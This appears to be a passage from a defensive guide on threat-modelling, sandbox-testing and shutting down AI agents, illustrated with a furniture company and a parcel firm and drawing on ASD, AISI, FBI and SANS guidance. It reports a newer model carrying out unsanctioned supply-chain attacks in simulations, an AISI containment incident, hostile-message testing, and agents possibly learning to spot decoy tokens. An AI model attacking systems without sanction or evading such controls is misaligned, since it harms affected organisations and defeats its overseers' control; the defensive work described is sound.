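The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, is for organisations that test AI models and agents for cyber capability or for use in cyber defence. It focuses on tests in which agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or in which testers have weakened the model's safeguards. Its first recommendation is to model how agents could misuse their tools, permissions or network access. It also recommends short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke, and warns against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards.

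ASD excludes production environments, where agents do real work, and for those it refers readers to the earlier joint guidance on adopting agents. The furniture company can still use the approach to test its agent on a copy of the website, with a mailbox of invented customers and a payment account that cannot reach a real bank. The copy should use the same harness as the live system, since a test with different tools or permissions would reveal little about the real agent. ASD has issued separate guidance on how agent harnesses affect security, governance and operational risk.

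If the company sends the copy 60 hostile messages and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be almost 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence and assuming the attempts are independent, so the test would barely rule out the figure in the company's original calculation. About 300 failed attempts would lower the upper limit to 1 per cent, but only for attacks like those in the test. The company would do better to assume that some message will succeed and check that the caps hold when it does. A tester can check this by requesting £501 directly from the payment software, without having to fool the model.

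### Testing the means of stopping the agent

The US and Australian agencies both want a fast way to stop an agent, and ASD also recommends testing the shutdown procedure. The furniture company must do at least three things that closing the chat window does not: pause the harness so that no new session starts, revoke the agent's keys, and find any job or unpublished change the agent has left.

A drill shows how long it takes to stop the agent. Suppose the agent goes wrong and submits a £500 payment every 20 seconds, and an employee needs 15 minutes to find the right password. By then the agent will have submitted 45 payments worth £22,500. The £2,000 cap would have blocked all but the first four. The drill may also show that only one person has the password and that person is away.

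Stopping the agent also causes harm, and people hesitate when they have not considered that harm beforehand. Saul suggests a decision tree showing what an organisation can isolate without breaking its live systems and what harm would result from doing nothing. The furniture company can suspend payments for a day with little harm, so any employee may do that on suspicion. Taking the website offline on a Saturday in May could lose thousands of pounds in sales, so the company might let only two named managers decide. It can also revoke the agent's access to the code while leaving the shop open, which will often be enough.

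Restarting deserves as much care. Johnson reports that the agencies want executives who know the relevant risks to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. At the furniture company, this means the agent stays off until the owner has seen the evidence and agrees that staff have closed the route.

### When to redo the model

A threat model describes one arrangement of model, tools, credentials and data. The company should reopen it when any of these changes.

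| Change | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The supplier replaces the agent's model with a newer one | Repeat the tests, and review any safeguard that relied on the old model's inability to do something |
| New tool | Staff add a web browser | Look for new outgoing channels and new combinations with existing tools |
| New credential | The agent gets a key to the stock system | Find out everything the key can open, then recalculate the blast radius |
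| New data source | The agent starts reading product reviews | List who can write to the source, and mark a trust boundary |

A newer model can behave worse in some respects. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models. AISI has also shown that agents can solve harder tasks when testers give them more computing power. The defender should therefore also treat a large increase in computing power as a change, even if the model's name stays the same.

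AISI's July incident illustrates what can happen when an old decision stays in force. The institute had judged the risk of giving agents open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as capabilities advanced. The original decision may well have been reasonable given what those models could do, but the procedure did not require anyone to review it.

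After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations and their environments. On 1 October 2026, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that all three were in place and that most evaluation activity could resume. AISI described the work, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported, as a first phase. It is too early to know how well the changes will contain the next generation of models.

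AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, instead of granting it by default. The furniture company can easily copy this change by recording the assumption behind every risk it accepts and the date the acceptance expires. If nobody renews the decision, the agent loses the permission. An entry might read: "The agent may send replies without review because it can see only the sender's orders. Review by 1 March, or when its access changes."

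An expiry date also protects against changes the company cannot see, such as new attack methods or an unannounced supplier update. A review every six months would once have been reasonable, but every three months now seems safer. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, October 2026) reports that recent progress has outpaced several of the practices organisations use to manage risk. That statement concerns leading developers, but their models soon reach ordinary businesses.

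### Organisations that run no agents

A parcel firm that delivers the company's furniture may have no agents, but other people's agents can still reach its customer portal, staff and suppliers. The firm cannot limit those agents' permissions, so its threat model should focus on what outsiders can reach and how quickly the firm can respond.

Speed matters more than the intruder's identity. FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, a guide for defenders, gathers several measurements:

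- In some recent intrusions, attackers went from first targeting a victim to privileged access in under three hours.
- In 2025, criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached, according to one security firm.
- In the fastest quarter of the intrusions that another firm investigated in 2025, data theft began within 72 minutes.

The two 2025 figures come from private firms' own cases and cover many kinds of intrusion, so they do not measure the effect of AI agents. They are still a good reason to settle approvals in advance. If the parcel firm needs 90 minutes to find a director who can authorise a shutdown, the fastest thieves will already have started copying its data.

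The FBI suggests that an organisation begin with one essential service and two protections it already has. The parcel firm might choose its portal, then test its limit on repeated requests and its ability to end a user's session. After each test, someone books a collection to confirm that customers can still use the portal. The firm also decides which protections run automatically and who can act at night without waiting for permission. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA also wants tighter access controls and advance authorisation.

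The threat model should cover suppliers too. The FBI describes a case in which attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer environments through a single provider. The parcel firm should list which suppliers can log in to its systems, remove access they no longer use, and learn how to cut off the remaining access. It should also find out how to report a suspected agent to the companies it deals with, because a victim may lose time looking for the right contact during an incident.

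Defenders can also add decoys easily. A canary token is a fake credential or file that has no legitimate use and raises an alarm when anyone touches it. SANS Institute expects that a careful human intruder may ignore one, but that an agent issuing thousands of commands could set it off within the first hour. This is not a measured detection rate, and a capable agent might learn to recognise decoys. An alarm still deserves immediate attention, because honest staff have almost no reason to touch the token.

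The rest of AISI's advice to outside organisations is mostly ordinary security. It advises them to get the basics right, check code and contributions from strangers carefully, and make the board responsible for security. It recommends that UK organisations use the National Cyber Security Centre's free Early Warning service and require Cyber Essentials, a certificate of basic security, throughout their supply chains.

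SANS also asks whether an organisation has rehearsed for two or more severe incidents in the same week. Automation makes such incidents more likely to coincide, because a small group can attack many organisations at once. The parcel firm may share an IT contractor with 20 other clients, and the firm should ask now who would get help first if they all called on the same morning.
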